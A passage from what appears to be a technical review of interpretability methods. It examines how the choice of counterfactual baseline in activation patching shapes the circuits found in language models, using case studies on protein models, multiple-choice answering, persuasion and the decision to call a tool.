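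Differences in structure don't necessarily mean differences in mechanism, either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a sequence of tokens that had appeared earlier in the prompt, but the tokens varied in how common they were in the models' training data. The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, and an analyst comparing diagrams would have reported a specialised mechanism for rare tokens.

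They then ran each circuit on the other kinds of tokens. Connections that seemed specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and answer from memory under another. In six of these models, direct ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests detected this difference.

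Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the clean inputs but not the type of baseline, and their circuits don't distinguish token positions, so they could have missed specialisation at particular positions. Their method still suits comparisons between baselines. An analyst can take the circuit found with one baseline and test it with another. If its score doesn't drop, the searches with the two baselines probably found different parts of the same mechanism, or chose differently among redundant parts.

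### Proteins and four ways to break a repeat

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, ran this kind of test for four counterfactuals. They studied protein language models, which treat a protein as a sequence of amino acids and learn to fill in missing ones. There are about twenty amino acids, so the model picks among many options. Proteins often contain the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations in one copy. When the researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, the model ESM-3 filled it in correctly 99% of the time if the natural copies were identical and 79% if they were only similar.

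To find the circuit, they corrupted the other copy, from which the model retrieves the answer. They compared circuits from four corruptions:

| Corruption of the other copy | What remains of it |
|---|---|
| Replace each amino acid with its most likely evolutionary substitute | Order and biochemical character |
| Replace half of the amino acids with their least likely substitutes | The other half |
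| Shuffle the segment | Composition but not order |
| Mask the whole segment | Only its length and position |

The score was the log-probability of the correct amino acid, with no foil. The circuit for each corruption started with the most important attention heads and MLP blocks, and more were added in order of importance until it reached 85% faithfulness. With the likely substitutes, the circuit for similar copies needed about 17% of the model's components, on average 158 of the 1,152 attention heads and 46 MLP blocks. The circuits for identical copies needed about 14%.

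The likely substitutes gave the smallest circuits at any level of faithfulness, though for identical copies the unlikely substitutes gave circuits of about the same size at the 85% threshold. The researchers measured the overlap between circuits by recall, the share of one circuit's components that another circuit also contains. Most components of the circuits from the likely substitutes also appeared in the circuits from the other corruptions, most clearly when the copies were similar rather than identical.

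Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of counterfactual affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism, and that likely substitutes ranked the important components better. Their evidence is that the small circuits also kept high faithfulness when tested with the corruptions that had produced larger ones. If the additional components were essential, the small circuits should have scored much lower. Nesting alone would not establish this, because we would also expect it if the corruptions removed different amounts of information. A likely substitute resembles the original amino acid, so components that respond only to its biochemical character would hardly change. Masking removes that character too, so the larger circuit could include the components that process it.

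The agreement was weaker for individual neurons. Of the neurons found with likely substitutes, 83.29% also appeared when the segment was shuffled. Among neurons that responded to biological categories, such as groups of similar amino acids, the share was 73.5%. The coarser comparison may also slightly overstate the agreement, because the circuit for similar copies includes most of the model's MLP blocks whatever the corruption, so those blocks will overlap almost automatically.

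The result is probably robust mainly because all four corruptions leave the masked copy alone and prevent the model from retrieving the answer from the other copy. In the name task, the "Mary gave" sentence changes which name to avoid, while the "Alice and Bob" sentence removes the name to copy. A closer protein equivalent would change only the amino acid that the model has to copy. The model could then still find the matching position, and the patch would isolate the copying step. None of the four corruptions does this, so the protein result shows that patching can find the same mechanism when one signal is removed in different ways, but not that it would do so if the counterfactual removed a different signal.

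The score also helped because it didn't depend on a foil, so changing the corruption never changed what the researchers measured. They kept only the sequences on which the corruption changed the model's prediction, and excluded milder corruptions, which affected 20% of the segment and disturbed the predictions less.

### Prompts that belong to one task

In the protein models, the kind of repeat mattered more than the kind of corruption. In ESM-3, circuits found on identical repeats didn't fully recover performance on similar repeats, but the circuit found on similar repeats worked on both. Some disagreement between studies may therefore come from treating a mixed set of prompts as one task.

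Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as sentences with three names instead of two, and found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then ran each circuit on related variants of the same task, and counted a transfer as failed if faithfulness fell by more than they would expect by chance.

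| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A model can use different circuits for prompts that researchers pool as one task, but the clear evidence comes from seven of 136 pairs. One-way transfer is ambiguous, since one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. Still, some one-way losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Each variant also needs its own counterfactual prompts, so these tests change the clean prompts and the baseline together.

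A circuit can score high on faithfulness even when it mixes mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama using equal numbers of addition prompts and box prompts. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the circuits found separately for each task. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit, so the search had combined two mechanisms.

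One proposal is to group the prompts by which connections matter for each one before averaging. In all seven pairs without transfer, this largely separated the variants without using their labels. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also divided clearly by variant. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones, so the method is more useful for suggesting a split than for confirming one.

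Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found a similar pattern within addition. Sun divided the problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, and compared how Gemma-2-2B's connections ranked on each type. The types formed roughly five families, including problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number. This division predicted behaviour, since swapping the operands could change the model's accuracy by more than 20%. The number of families depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same family. With a correlation threshold of 0.4 there was only one, and as the threshold approached 1 all 64 types separated.

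### What patching one head at a time leaves open

More counterfactual prompts don't remove every ambiguity. Kadu and colleagues explain why with two heads, A and B, where A's output feeds into B. Let the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes its output, and in the simplest case (a, b) moves along a line b = ma + c. When the researcher patches B, A keeps its clean value a₀, so (a, b) moves along the line a = a₀. If the clean prompt stays the same and the researcher patches only one head at a time, another counterfactual prompt only adds points on these two lines.

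Now take any hypothesis about how the logit difference depends on a and b, and add a multiple of this interaction term:

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

Suppose that heads A and B both have clean values of 0, and that B recomputes to a/2 when the researcher patches only A. One hypothesis gives the logit difference as a + 2b, and a rival adds the term 3a(b − a/2). This term is zero when the researcher patches only B, because a stays at 0, and when the researcher patches only A, because b becomes a/2. Both hypotheses therefore fit every single-head patch equally well. For example, both predict that moving B from 0 to 3 while A is at 0 adds 6 to the logit difference. If A is held at 2, the first still predicts an increase of 6, but the rival predicts 24.

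The problem grows with the number of heads. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients, and single-head patches on straight lines fix only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five heads, they fix 16 out of 56, leaving 71.4% undetermined. In real models the lines spread into bands, so single-head patches carry some information about the interaction. But in 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the mean-square signal from the interaction was more than ten times as large when the researchers patched both heads as when they patched one.

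Their direct test needs two further measurements, one with both heads patched and one with A patched while B stays at its clean value:

change in B's effect = Y(both patched) − Y(A patched, B held clean) − Y(B patched) + Y(clean)

Y is the logit difference. The result is zero if B has the same effect whether or not A changes. In the example above, it is 0 for the first hypothesis and 18 for the rival.

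This test, with S-Inhibition heads as A and Name Movers as B, produced the median shift of 2.62% mentioned earlier. That is the median across 31 runs, each averaged over 256 combinations of patched outputs. The largest change within each run had a median of 17.4%. A second experiment on 24 new prompts met both limits on size the researchers had set in advance. They also tested early heads with no known role in the task, but most of those changes were too small to distinguish reliably from numerical error, so they could not say whether the published pairs interact more than unrelated heads do.

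The test fixes the Name Mover's output in every measurement, so it shows only that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively. It doesn't measure how an S-Inhibition head changes what a Name Mover attends to and copies. The published circuit works through this effect, which is also probably why replacing "John" with "Mary" identified different heads than inserting random names did.

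## Multiple-choice questions: content, position and letter

The name task has two plausible answers. A four-option question is the simplest extension of it, because the prompt lists every option and the model answers with a single token, usually a letter. The right answer has content, a position in the list and a letter, and a counterfactual prompt can change any of the three. These correspond to a tool's function, its position in the menu and its name.

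In one of the MIB benchmark's tasks, the prompt states a colour and the model only has to find the matching letter. Mueller and colleagues wrote nine counterfactuals for each question in this task. The table shows seven of them for one question. The other two combine a new position with numbers or with a new colour.

| Change | Statement in the question | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
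| None (clean prompt) | Salmon meat is pink | A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. pink | D |
| Noun | A banana is pink | A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. pink | D |
| Colour | Salmon meat is yellow | A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. yellow | D |
| Noun and colour | A banana is yellow | A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. yellow | D |
| Position | Salmon meat is pink | A. gray, B. black, C. pink, D. white | C |
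| Numbers for letters | Salmon meat is pink | 1. gray, 2. black, 3. white, 4. pink | 4 |
| Random letters | Salmon meat is pink | E. gray, Z. black, F. white, L. pink | L |
| Position and random letters | Salmon meat is pink | E. gray, Z. black, F. pink, L. white | F |

This example illustrates their point that the counterfactual largely defines the task. Moving pink from fourth place to third also changes its letter from D to C, so comparing these two prompts can't show whether a component encodes "third" or "C". Changing the labels changes the letter but keeps the position. Changing the colour leaves the answer at D, so there is no second answer to compare it with. Patching between those two prompts is informative only if it creates a conflict, for instance by making the model look for yellow in a list that contains pink instead.

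A counterfactual prompt is also of little use if the model can't answer it. Qwen-2.5 0.5B correctly answered every original question and every question with numbers, but only 52% of those with random letters. Llama-3.1 8B scored 92% on the originals, 70% when only the noun changed, 72% when only the colour changed and 96% when both changed. Accuracy probably fell in the single-change cases because "A banana is pink" and "Salmon meat is yellow" contradict what the model has learned, while "A banana is yellow" doesn't. Changing only the noun or the colour therefore also changes whether the prompt agrees with what the model has learned.

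### From correct letters to decisive layers

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) looked for the components that choose the letter in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. It used exam-style questions on six subjects from the MMLU benchmark. For each component, it measured how far the component's output raised the correct letter's logit above the average for A, B, C and D. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary instead would also have credited components that only favour letters over other tokens.

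Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, but 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive effect. They included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy that letter into the output. Other heads, called content gatherers, attend to the text of the right option and supply the information that determines where the correct letter heads attend.

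Lieberum and his co-authors then patched all 45 components from one question into another with a different correct letter, which recovered most of the model's performance. The two questions were independent samples, so their subject matter, options and answer positions could all differ. The result shows that these components carry the choice, but not whether they carry it as a position or as a letter.

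To find out, the researchers changed the labels. If the heads select "the Nth item in a list", they should work equally well with any labels. On ordinary questions, three directions in the heads' internal states had been enough to reproduce their attention. With random capital letters, the same directions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With numbers, Chinchilla did poorly at the task and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The signal is therefore partly about list position in general and partly specific to A, B, C and D.

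*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used more closely matched prompts. Each question had four versions, with the right option at A, B, C or D. The researchers copied the whole residual stream at the last token from one version into another, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the answer switched decisively at layer 24, both on a simple colour-copying task and on HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday situations continue. Layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect on HellaSwag. A single attention head in layer 24 was responsible for the switch.

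Wiegreffe and colleagues got a different result when they kept the right option in place and changed only the labels. Copying the state from a prompt labelled A to D into one labelled 1 to 4 pointed to layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the right answer and layer 29 the label at that position. On this reading, copying layer 24 from the lettered prompt transfers "fourth" into a prompt where the right answer is already fourth, so nothing changes. By layer 29, the model has converted "fourth" to "D", so the patch replaces "4" with "D".

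Layer 29 also stood out on prompts with the random letters Q, Z, R and X as labels. Olmo first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C or D, although none of these was a label in the prompt, and then switched abruptly to the right label at layer 29. When the labels were numbers, it did not go through A, B, C or D first. The decisive layer thus depends on whether the counterfactual moves the answer or changes its label, but these experiments never varied position and label separately within one pair of prompts.

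### Matching options across two prompts

Both studies patched mainly at the last token, just before the model answers. A model may choose an option earlier, while reading the list, so Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, also patched the newline after each option. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset and on a colour task, in which they replaced the names of objects with "this object" so that the model couldn't answer from memory.

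They used two kinds of counterfactual prompt. One swaps the right option's letter with another option's, and the other swaps its content. Here are both for one of their questions, which states that the object is white, with A and C as the letters involved:

| Prompt | First option | Second option | Third option | Fourth option | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (A) white | (B) grey | (C) black | (D) brown | A |
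| Moved letter | (C) white | (B) grey | (A) black | (D) brown | C |
| Moved content | (A) black | (B) grey | (C) white | (D) brown | C |

The two counterfactual prompts contain the same pairs of letter and colour, and differ only in the order of the options.

Patching normally copies a state to the same place in the other prompt, but that place is ambiguous once options have moved. The clean state after "(A) white" could go to the option that contains "white" or to the option with the letter A. Wong and colleagues tried both, and did the same for the option involved in the swap.

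They also varied how much of the state they copied. A full-vector patch replaces the whole residual stream at the newline. A one-direction patch replaces only a single coordinate, which they found with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the state's entries. They trained the probe to predict whether the option just before the newline was the right one. Its weights define a direction w of length 1, and the patch is

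patched state = counterfactual state + (w · clean state − w · counterfactual state) w

For example, if w points along the first axis, a clean state of (3, 1) and a counterfactual state of (−2, 5) give a patched state of (3, 5), which differs from the counterfactual state only in the coordinate that signals correctness.

They measured each patch's faithfulness using the logit of the clean answer alone instead of a logit difference. A score of 1 means the logit of A returns to its value in the clean run. Because this metric doesn't compare A with another letter, a patch that raised the logits of all four letters would also look like a recovery. The third column below shows which option in the counterfactual prompt receives the clean state of "(A) white".

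| Counterfactual | Options matched by | "(A) white" goes to | Llama, one direction | Llama, full vector | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved letter | Content | (C) white, first | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.047 | 0.760 |
| Moved letter | Letter | (A) black, third | 0.870 | 0.937 | 0.450 | 0.717 |
| Moved content | Content | (C) white, third | −0.281 | 0.702 | −0.003 | 0.713 |
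| Moved content | Letter | (A) black, first | 0.747 | 0.178 | 0.380 | 0.910 |

The one-direction patch works when the researchers match options by letter and fails when they match them by content. Wong and colleagues infer that the states between options contain a small component tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that the patch transfers correctness values between options. White is the right answer in both prompts, so its correctness coordinate should be high in both. Matching by content replaces one high value with another, so we would expect almost no effect. Matching by letter gives white's high value to black and black's low value to white. The model then treats black as the right option and answers with its letter, A.

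A direction that marks the right option but not its letter would therefore produce the same pattern. Copying white's high value to "(B) grey" instead, and lowering white's own value, could separate the two explanations. The model should answer B if the direction only marks the right option, and A if it also carries the letter.

The score of −0.281 means the patch pushed the logit of A below its value in the unpatched counterfactual run. Here, matching by content moves a value from the first position to the third. Wong and colleagues found that the first option looks unusual in both models' internal states, perhaps because there is nothing yet to compare it with. The coordinate for a right answer may differ between the first and third positions, which would explain why this patch has any effect.

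Patching the full vector gives different results. When the letter moves and options are matched by content, white is first in both prompts and only its letter differs. Llama's score of 1.02 therefore suggests that the state after an option carries the option's letter and that later layers use that letter. When the content moves instead, Llama scores 0.702 if options are matched by content but 0.178 if they are matched by letter.

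That last score is surprising because the full vector includes the correctness coordinate, which scores 0.747 when copied alone. Something else in the vector must counteract it. Wong and colleagues suggest that the copied state conflicts with its surroundings, since a state computed after "white" now follows the word "black". But the same full-vector patch scores 0.910 in Qwen, well above the one-direction patch, so this conflict doesn't occur in all language models.

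### Does the model choose before it names the letter?

Wong and colleagues propose that models answer in two stages. A model first selects an option soon after reading the whole list, then converts that choice into a letter as it reaches the point where it must answer.

Most of the evidence comes from a second probe, which predicts which of the four options wins. It became accurate in the middle layers at the newline after the last option, which comes before the word "Answer". At the tokens "Answer: (" it became accurate only in later layers. The training prompts always listed the options as A, B, C and D, so the probe could have learned either the winner's position or its letter. The researchers therefore shuffled the letters without changing the order of the options. With the letters shuffled, the probe identified only the winner's position at the end of the list and only its letter near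 the answer.

They describe the early choice as one in "content space", but the probe predicts a position. The options' contents change from question to question, so a classifier with four fixed outputs can't represent them.

The patching results support the late stage better than the early one. When Wong and colleagues copied the part of the state that this second probe reads, faithfulness was negligible at the end of the list and at the word "Answer", but rose sharply at the final opening bracket, where some scores exceeded 1. So although the winner's position is present at the end of the list, restoring it there doesn't recover the answer.

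The early signal may be a by-product that the model never uses. It may also be redundant, because the states after the individual options remain unpatched and the model could work out the winner from them again. Patches at those earlier newlines succeed, which fits a model that marks each option as it reads and compares the marks only when it has to answer. Patching the end of the list together with all the option boundaries would help distinguish these possibilities.

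The account also rests on two fairly small models and one prompt format. Wong and colleagues caution that models may work differently when users ask for an explanation or for the answer in words. They warn against comparing the two kinds of probe too closely, since the correctness patch changes one direction and the winner patch changes several.

### One pair of prompts, three possible answers

Mueller and colleagues separated position from letter by changing both at once. Their hypothesis, similar to the two-stage account, is that the model first computes the position of the right answer, then retrieves the label at that position. They test each step by copying the part of the state that supposedly encodes it and checking whether the output matches the hypothesis's prediction.

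In the clean prompt, the salmon question has pink at D, in fourth place. The counterfactual version has the options E. gray, Z. black, F. pink and L. white. A patch that transfers only the position should make the model answer C, the label of the third option in the clean prompt. A patch that transfers only the letter should make it answer F, and one that transfers neither should leave the answer at D. If the counterfactual moved pink to third place but kept the original labels, the first two patches would be indistinguishable because both would lead to C.

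The table gives the percentage of patches that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers and over three kinds of counterfactual: a new position, random letters, and both together. The figure in brackets is for the best layer. Mueller and colleagues left out questions that the model got wrong in either version.

| Target | What the patch copies | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
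|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Full vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) |
| Position | Learned directions | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) |
| Letter | Full vector | 61 (100) | 77 (100) | 35 (99) |
| Letter | Learned directions | 95 (97) | 94 (100) | 86 (95) |

The full vector scores well in some layers but poorly on average, because it transfers position and letter together. Its near-perfect best scores for the letter mean little, since copying the final state at the last token copies the model's output. The learned directions come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains them so that swapping them gives the predicted answer. With DAS, the position appears in Gemma's middle layers, first at the token of the correct letter and then at the last token. Results on ARC-Easy follow the same pattern, with position scores averaging 74% to 76% with DAS and 43% to 47% with the full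 vector.

This is better evidence for separate position and letter signals than the difference between Olmo's layers 24 and 29, because a single patch can have three distinguishable outcomes. Still, DAS optimises the same score that the benchmark reports, and the colour task has only 110 training questions. Mueller and colleagues also searched only the correct letter's token and the last token of the prompt, so they couldn't have found the signal that Wong and colleagues read at the newline after the last option.

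*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports results on the same benchmark from a team that added non-linear functions to DAS during training. The average score for position rose from 77% to 81% in Llama and from 78% to 81% in Qwen. The task's organisers warn that such flexible functions can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't contain. They ask for further checks that the method locates the position in the model rather than computing it itself.

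### Averages and learned constants on the same questions

MIB also compares baselines for finding whole circuits. Mueller and colleagues ran attribution patching on the connections between components, with three different replacements for the clean activations: those from a counterfactual prompt, the mean over the dataset, or a learned constant of the kind that Li and Janson proposed. They tested circuits of many sizes and measured how far faithfulness was from 1 on average, so lower scores are better. These are the results for the colour questions:

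| How they found the circuit | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Mean | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Learned constant | 0.11 | Not run | Not run |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Counterfactual prompts appear to be the best baseline, but the test is biased towards them. Mueller and colleagues scored every circuit by replacing the activations outside it with activations from counterfactual prompts, whichever baseline they had used to find it. They acknowledge that this gives circuits found with counterfactual prompts an advantage, because the test resembles the search. To learn whether those circuits are better in general, we would need to score all the circuits with means and constants too.

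The lead of counterfactual prompts over the learned constant may also be partly luck, since each test set for this task has only 50 questions. On a second, private set, Qwen scored 0.12 with counterfactual prompts, 0.11 with the constant and still 0.21 with the mean. On ARC-Easy, Llama scored 0.28 with the mean and 0.11 with counterfactual prompts on the public set, but 0.19 and 0.20 on the private set.

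A second measure, which gives higher scores to circuits that push the model towards the right answer, shows a clearer difference. For Qwen on the colour questions, counterfactual prompts scored 0.85, while the mean and the learned constant both scored 0.29, barely above the 0.27 for random connections. So the learned constant came close to counterfactual prompts at finding connections with a strong effect in either direction, but was hardly better than chance at picking out the helpful ones.

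The shared task kept MIB's counterfactuals and looked for better search methods. One team averaged the scores from several methods and reached 0.04 for Qwen on the first measure, slightly better than the previous best of 0.05. Another found that some connections help on some samples of a task and hurt on others, and kept only those whose effect had a consistent sign. Their circuits scored 0.07 for Gemma, close to the best baseline's 0.06, but 0.45 for Llama, much worse than the best baseline's 0.09. The organisers found no clear winner across tasks and measures.

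### Leaving the menu unchanged

All these counterfactuals rewrite the question or its options. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) left both unchanged and preceded the options with a passage arguing for a particular wrong answer. For the baseline, they replaced this passage with a neutral sentence. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly after the neutral sentence but answered with the wrong answer argued for in the passage after reading it.

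In models from four families (Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3), copying a single component's output from the neutral run into the persuaded run usually had almost no effect on the probability of the right answer, but copying the output of any of a few attention heads in the middle layers raised it substantially. In the Llama model, head 24 of layer 17 had the largest effect. Its outputs form four clusters, one for each option, and successful persuasion moves the output from the right option's cluster to the promoted option's cluster. The head copies whichever option it attends to, and the passage changes where it attends.

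Sun and colleagues call these decision heads and distinguish them from Chinchilla's correct letter heads, because decision heads attend to the text of the options rather than to their letters. But the clusters can't represent the text, since they stay the same across questions with different options. They must represent position or letter, which the comparison can't separate because the first option is always A and the second is always B.

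The persuasion baseline also cancels anything the model does the same way after both passages, such as linking each option to its letter. That may be why this search found heads that read the options and the Chinchilla study found heads that read the letters. But the two studies used different models as well as different baselines, and only running both comparisons on one model would show whether it contains both kinds of head.

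## Whether to call a tool: changing one verb in a long prompt

A model answering a multiple-choice question has to pick an option, but an agent can reply in text without calling any of its tools. The decision whether to call a tool has two outcomes however many tools the prompt lists, so it is the easiest part of tool use to study with patching. The difficulty is finding a second prompt that changes this decision and little else. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* creates such a prompt by replacing a single verb.

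### One verb among several hundred tokens

The main model in the study is Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. The researchers call the first part of each prompt the scaffold. It contains role instructions, a schema for each tool, and a format template that shows how to write a tool call. In the main experiments the only tool is write_file. The user's request, such as "Save the function body in solve.py", comes after the scaffold and is followed by a programming task.

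The counterfactual prompt is identical except that "Save" becomes "Explore". The researchers use five execution verbs (add, build, complete, save and write) and five analysis verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review and study). Qwen3-8B often calls the tool after an execution verb and replies in text after an analysis verb.

Qwen3 opens every tool call with a special marker that it uses for nothing else. The researchers switch off written reasoning, which avoids the question of whether the decision comes before the reasoning. The first output token is then either the marker or the start of a text reply, and the researchers count a call whenever the marker has the highest logit. They don't need to pick a foil, because every other token counts as not calling.

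The researchers built 500 pairs for each of seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, using 300 to develop the explanation and 200 to test it. The pairs for five models used programming tasks. Those for the other two, Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, used conversations from the telecom part of τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They kept a pair only if the model called the tool after the execution verb and replied in text after the analysis verb.

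This filter guarantees that every pair has an effect to explain, but it restricts the explanation to prompts where the verb is decisive. The filter drops any task where the model would write the file whatever the verb, and the model may handle such tasks differently. The 200 test pairs passed the same filter, so they can't show how the model behaves on the dropped tasks.

### From the verb to the last token

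The researchers used denoising, copying the residual stream from the execution run into the analysis run at one layer and one position at a time. They patched either the verb or the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its first output token. The patch worked at the verb in early layers and at the last token in later layers. Patching the last token at the input to layer 24 restored the call on 100% of the test pairs.

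The patch at the last token succeeds with a third of the layers remaining. This early success is informative because any such patch has to succeed by the final layer.

To find what these states have in common, the researchers averaged the difference between them over the 300 training pairs:

tool-call vector = mean(execution state − analysis state), at the last token and the input to layer 24

This vector is a steering direction. When the researchers added it to the state in analysis runs, the call rate on the test pairs rose from 0% to 100%. When they subtracted it in execution runs, the rate fell from 100% to 0%. The marker's average logit was 25.11 after analysis verbs, and adding the vector raised it to 32.50. The average was 32.28 after execution verbs, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 24.80. Each change therefore covered slightly more than the full gap between the two original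 averages.

sufficiency = (32.50 − 25.11) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 1.03

necessity = (32.28 − 24.80) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 1.04

Across the seven models, sufficiency ranged from 0.81 to 1.03 and necessity from 0.61 to 1.04.

In a separate test, the researchers estimated a new vector at each of four neighbouring layers. At layer 22, adding the vector made the model call a tool on 82.0% of analysis prompts, but the model still called one on 45.7% of execution prompts when the vector was subtracted. Layer 24 was the earliest of the four at which both interventions worked every time. A random vector of the same length also had the most effect there, producing calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, compared with at most 0.3% at the other three layers.

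### What the verb pair leaves out

Both prompts in a pair contain the same scaffold, so the comparison cancels whatever the scaffold contributes equally to both. For example, one attention head in layer 33 attends more to the format template after execution verbs. It directly adds 24.58 to the marker's logit after an execution verb and 11.13 after an analysis verb. The comparison includes only the difference of 13.45 and leaves out the 11.13 that the head adds in both cases.

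To measure the scaffold's effect, the researchers removed parts of it and recorded the probability of the marker. They copied no internal states between runs, so the prompts' different lengths didn't matter. They used analysis verbs and five neutral ones: consider, handle, take, use and process.

| Scaffold | Probability of a call, neutral verb | Probability of a call, analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
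| Complete | 0.8486 | 0.0038 |
| No tool schema | 0.9521 | 0.4108 |
| Schema replaced by other text of equal length | 0.7311 | 0.1553 |
| No format template | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| Format template alone | 1.0000 | 0.9952 |

With the format template alone, the model almost always starts a call, even though the prompt defines no tool. The schema mostly makes the model sensitive to the wording of the request. A researcher with only the verb pairs could not have found either effect.

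However, the template result shows only that the template makes the tool-call marker likely, not that it makes the model inclined to use a tool. The template contains the instruction to open calls with this marker. Without it, the model might still try to write the file in some other notation, and a test that checks only for the marker would miss the attempt.

The verb pairs also hold the choice of tool fixed, and the effect of a verb turns out to depend on it. The researchers crossed two verbs with two tools, using 100 requests for each combination:

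| Verb | Calls with write_file | Calls with submit_review |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 100% | 34% |
| Review | 4% | 100% |

"Review" therefore discourages a call only when the available tool can't submit a review.

### Suppressing a default or triggering a call

A verb pair shows that two requests differ, but not which of them departs from the model's usual behaviour. Neutral verbs already lead to a call with a probability of about 0.85, so the researchers argue that the scaffold makes calling the default. In their view, analysis verbs suppress this default, and execution verbs mostly leave it alone rather than trigger calls.

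They measured the call rate for several kinds of request on another set of 300 tasks. The last column shows each mean probability converted to log-odds.

| Request | Call rate | Mean probability | Log-odds of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task with no verb | 32.3% | 0.3310 | −0.7 |
| Neutral verb and task | 86.7% | 0.8547 | 1.8 |
| Analysis verb and task | 0.0% | 0.0080 | −4.8 |
| Execution verb and task | 100.0% | 0.9993 | 7.3 |

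Compared with neutral verbs, analysis verbs lower the call rate by 86.7 percentage points and execution verbs raise it by only 13.3, which fits the researchers' account. But if the baseline is the task with no verb, execution verbs have the larger effect, raising the rate by 67.7 points, while analysis verbs lower it by 32.3. Neither baseline is obviously the right one. Neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process" are instructions to do something, so they may already have part of an execution verb's effect, while a task with no verb is an unusual request.

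On the log-odds scale, execution verbs raise the call rate by 5.5 relative to neutral verbs and analysis verbs lower it by 6.6, so the two effects are nearly the same size. The log-odds of a mean are only a rough guide to the typical prompt, but they suggest that the raw call rate misses much of the effect of execution verbs because it can't rise above 100%.

The researchers also base their case for suppression on the model's internal states. The difference along the tool-call vector grows fastest in layers 20 to 23, where MLPs contribute 77.7% of it. The researchers decomposed the MLP outputs with transcoders, which approximate an MLP's output as a sum of features, each with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the prompt. Features that were more active after analysis verbs contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active after execution verbs. In the other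 six models, this ratio ranged from 1.30 to 3.26.

They then silenced five of the features that push hardest against the vector after analysis verbs. This raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5% in the same setup. When they silenced random suppressing features from the same layers instead, the rate was 2.5%. The five features therefore reduce calls, although they account for only about 9% of the difference along the vector.

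Another experiment fits the suppression account less well. The researchers swapped all the MLP outputs of layers 20 to 23 at the last token between the paired runs. In analysis runs, the outputs from the execution run raised the call rate from 3% to 95%. In execution runs, the outputs from the analysis run lowered it only from 100% to 93%. If these layers stopped calls mainly by adding suppression, the second swap should have prevented more of them. It may have prevented so few partly because it also changed the state in directions other than the tool-call vector. When the researchers reversed those other changes, the rate fell to 58%.

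Patching between neutral and analysis requests, and separately between neutral and execution requests, would test the account more directly. The researchers used neutral requests only to measure behaviour. Their evidence indicates that the model strongly tends to call a tool in this setting and that analysis verbs suppress this tendency, but it doesn't show that execution verbs contribute little.

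### New tools, long conversations and requests without a verb

To test whether the vector works outside the filtered coding pairs, the researchers first applied it to web search, database queries and email, with new tools and new verbs such as "retrieve" and "dispatch". They kept its direction but adjusted its length for each domain. The vector changed the decision on all 100 pairs in each domain, in both directions, while a random vector of equal length changed none. This was a fairly easy test, because the prompts still used the original scaffold and those in each pair differed by one verb.

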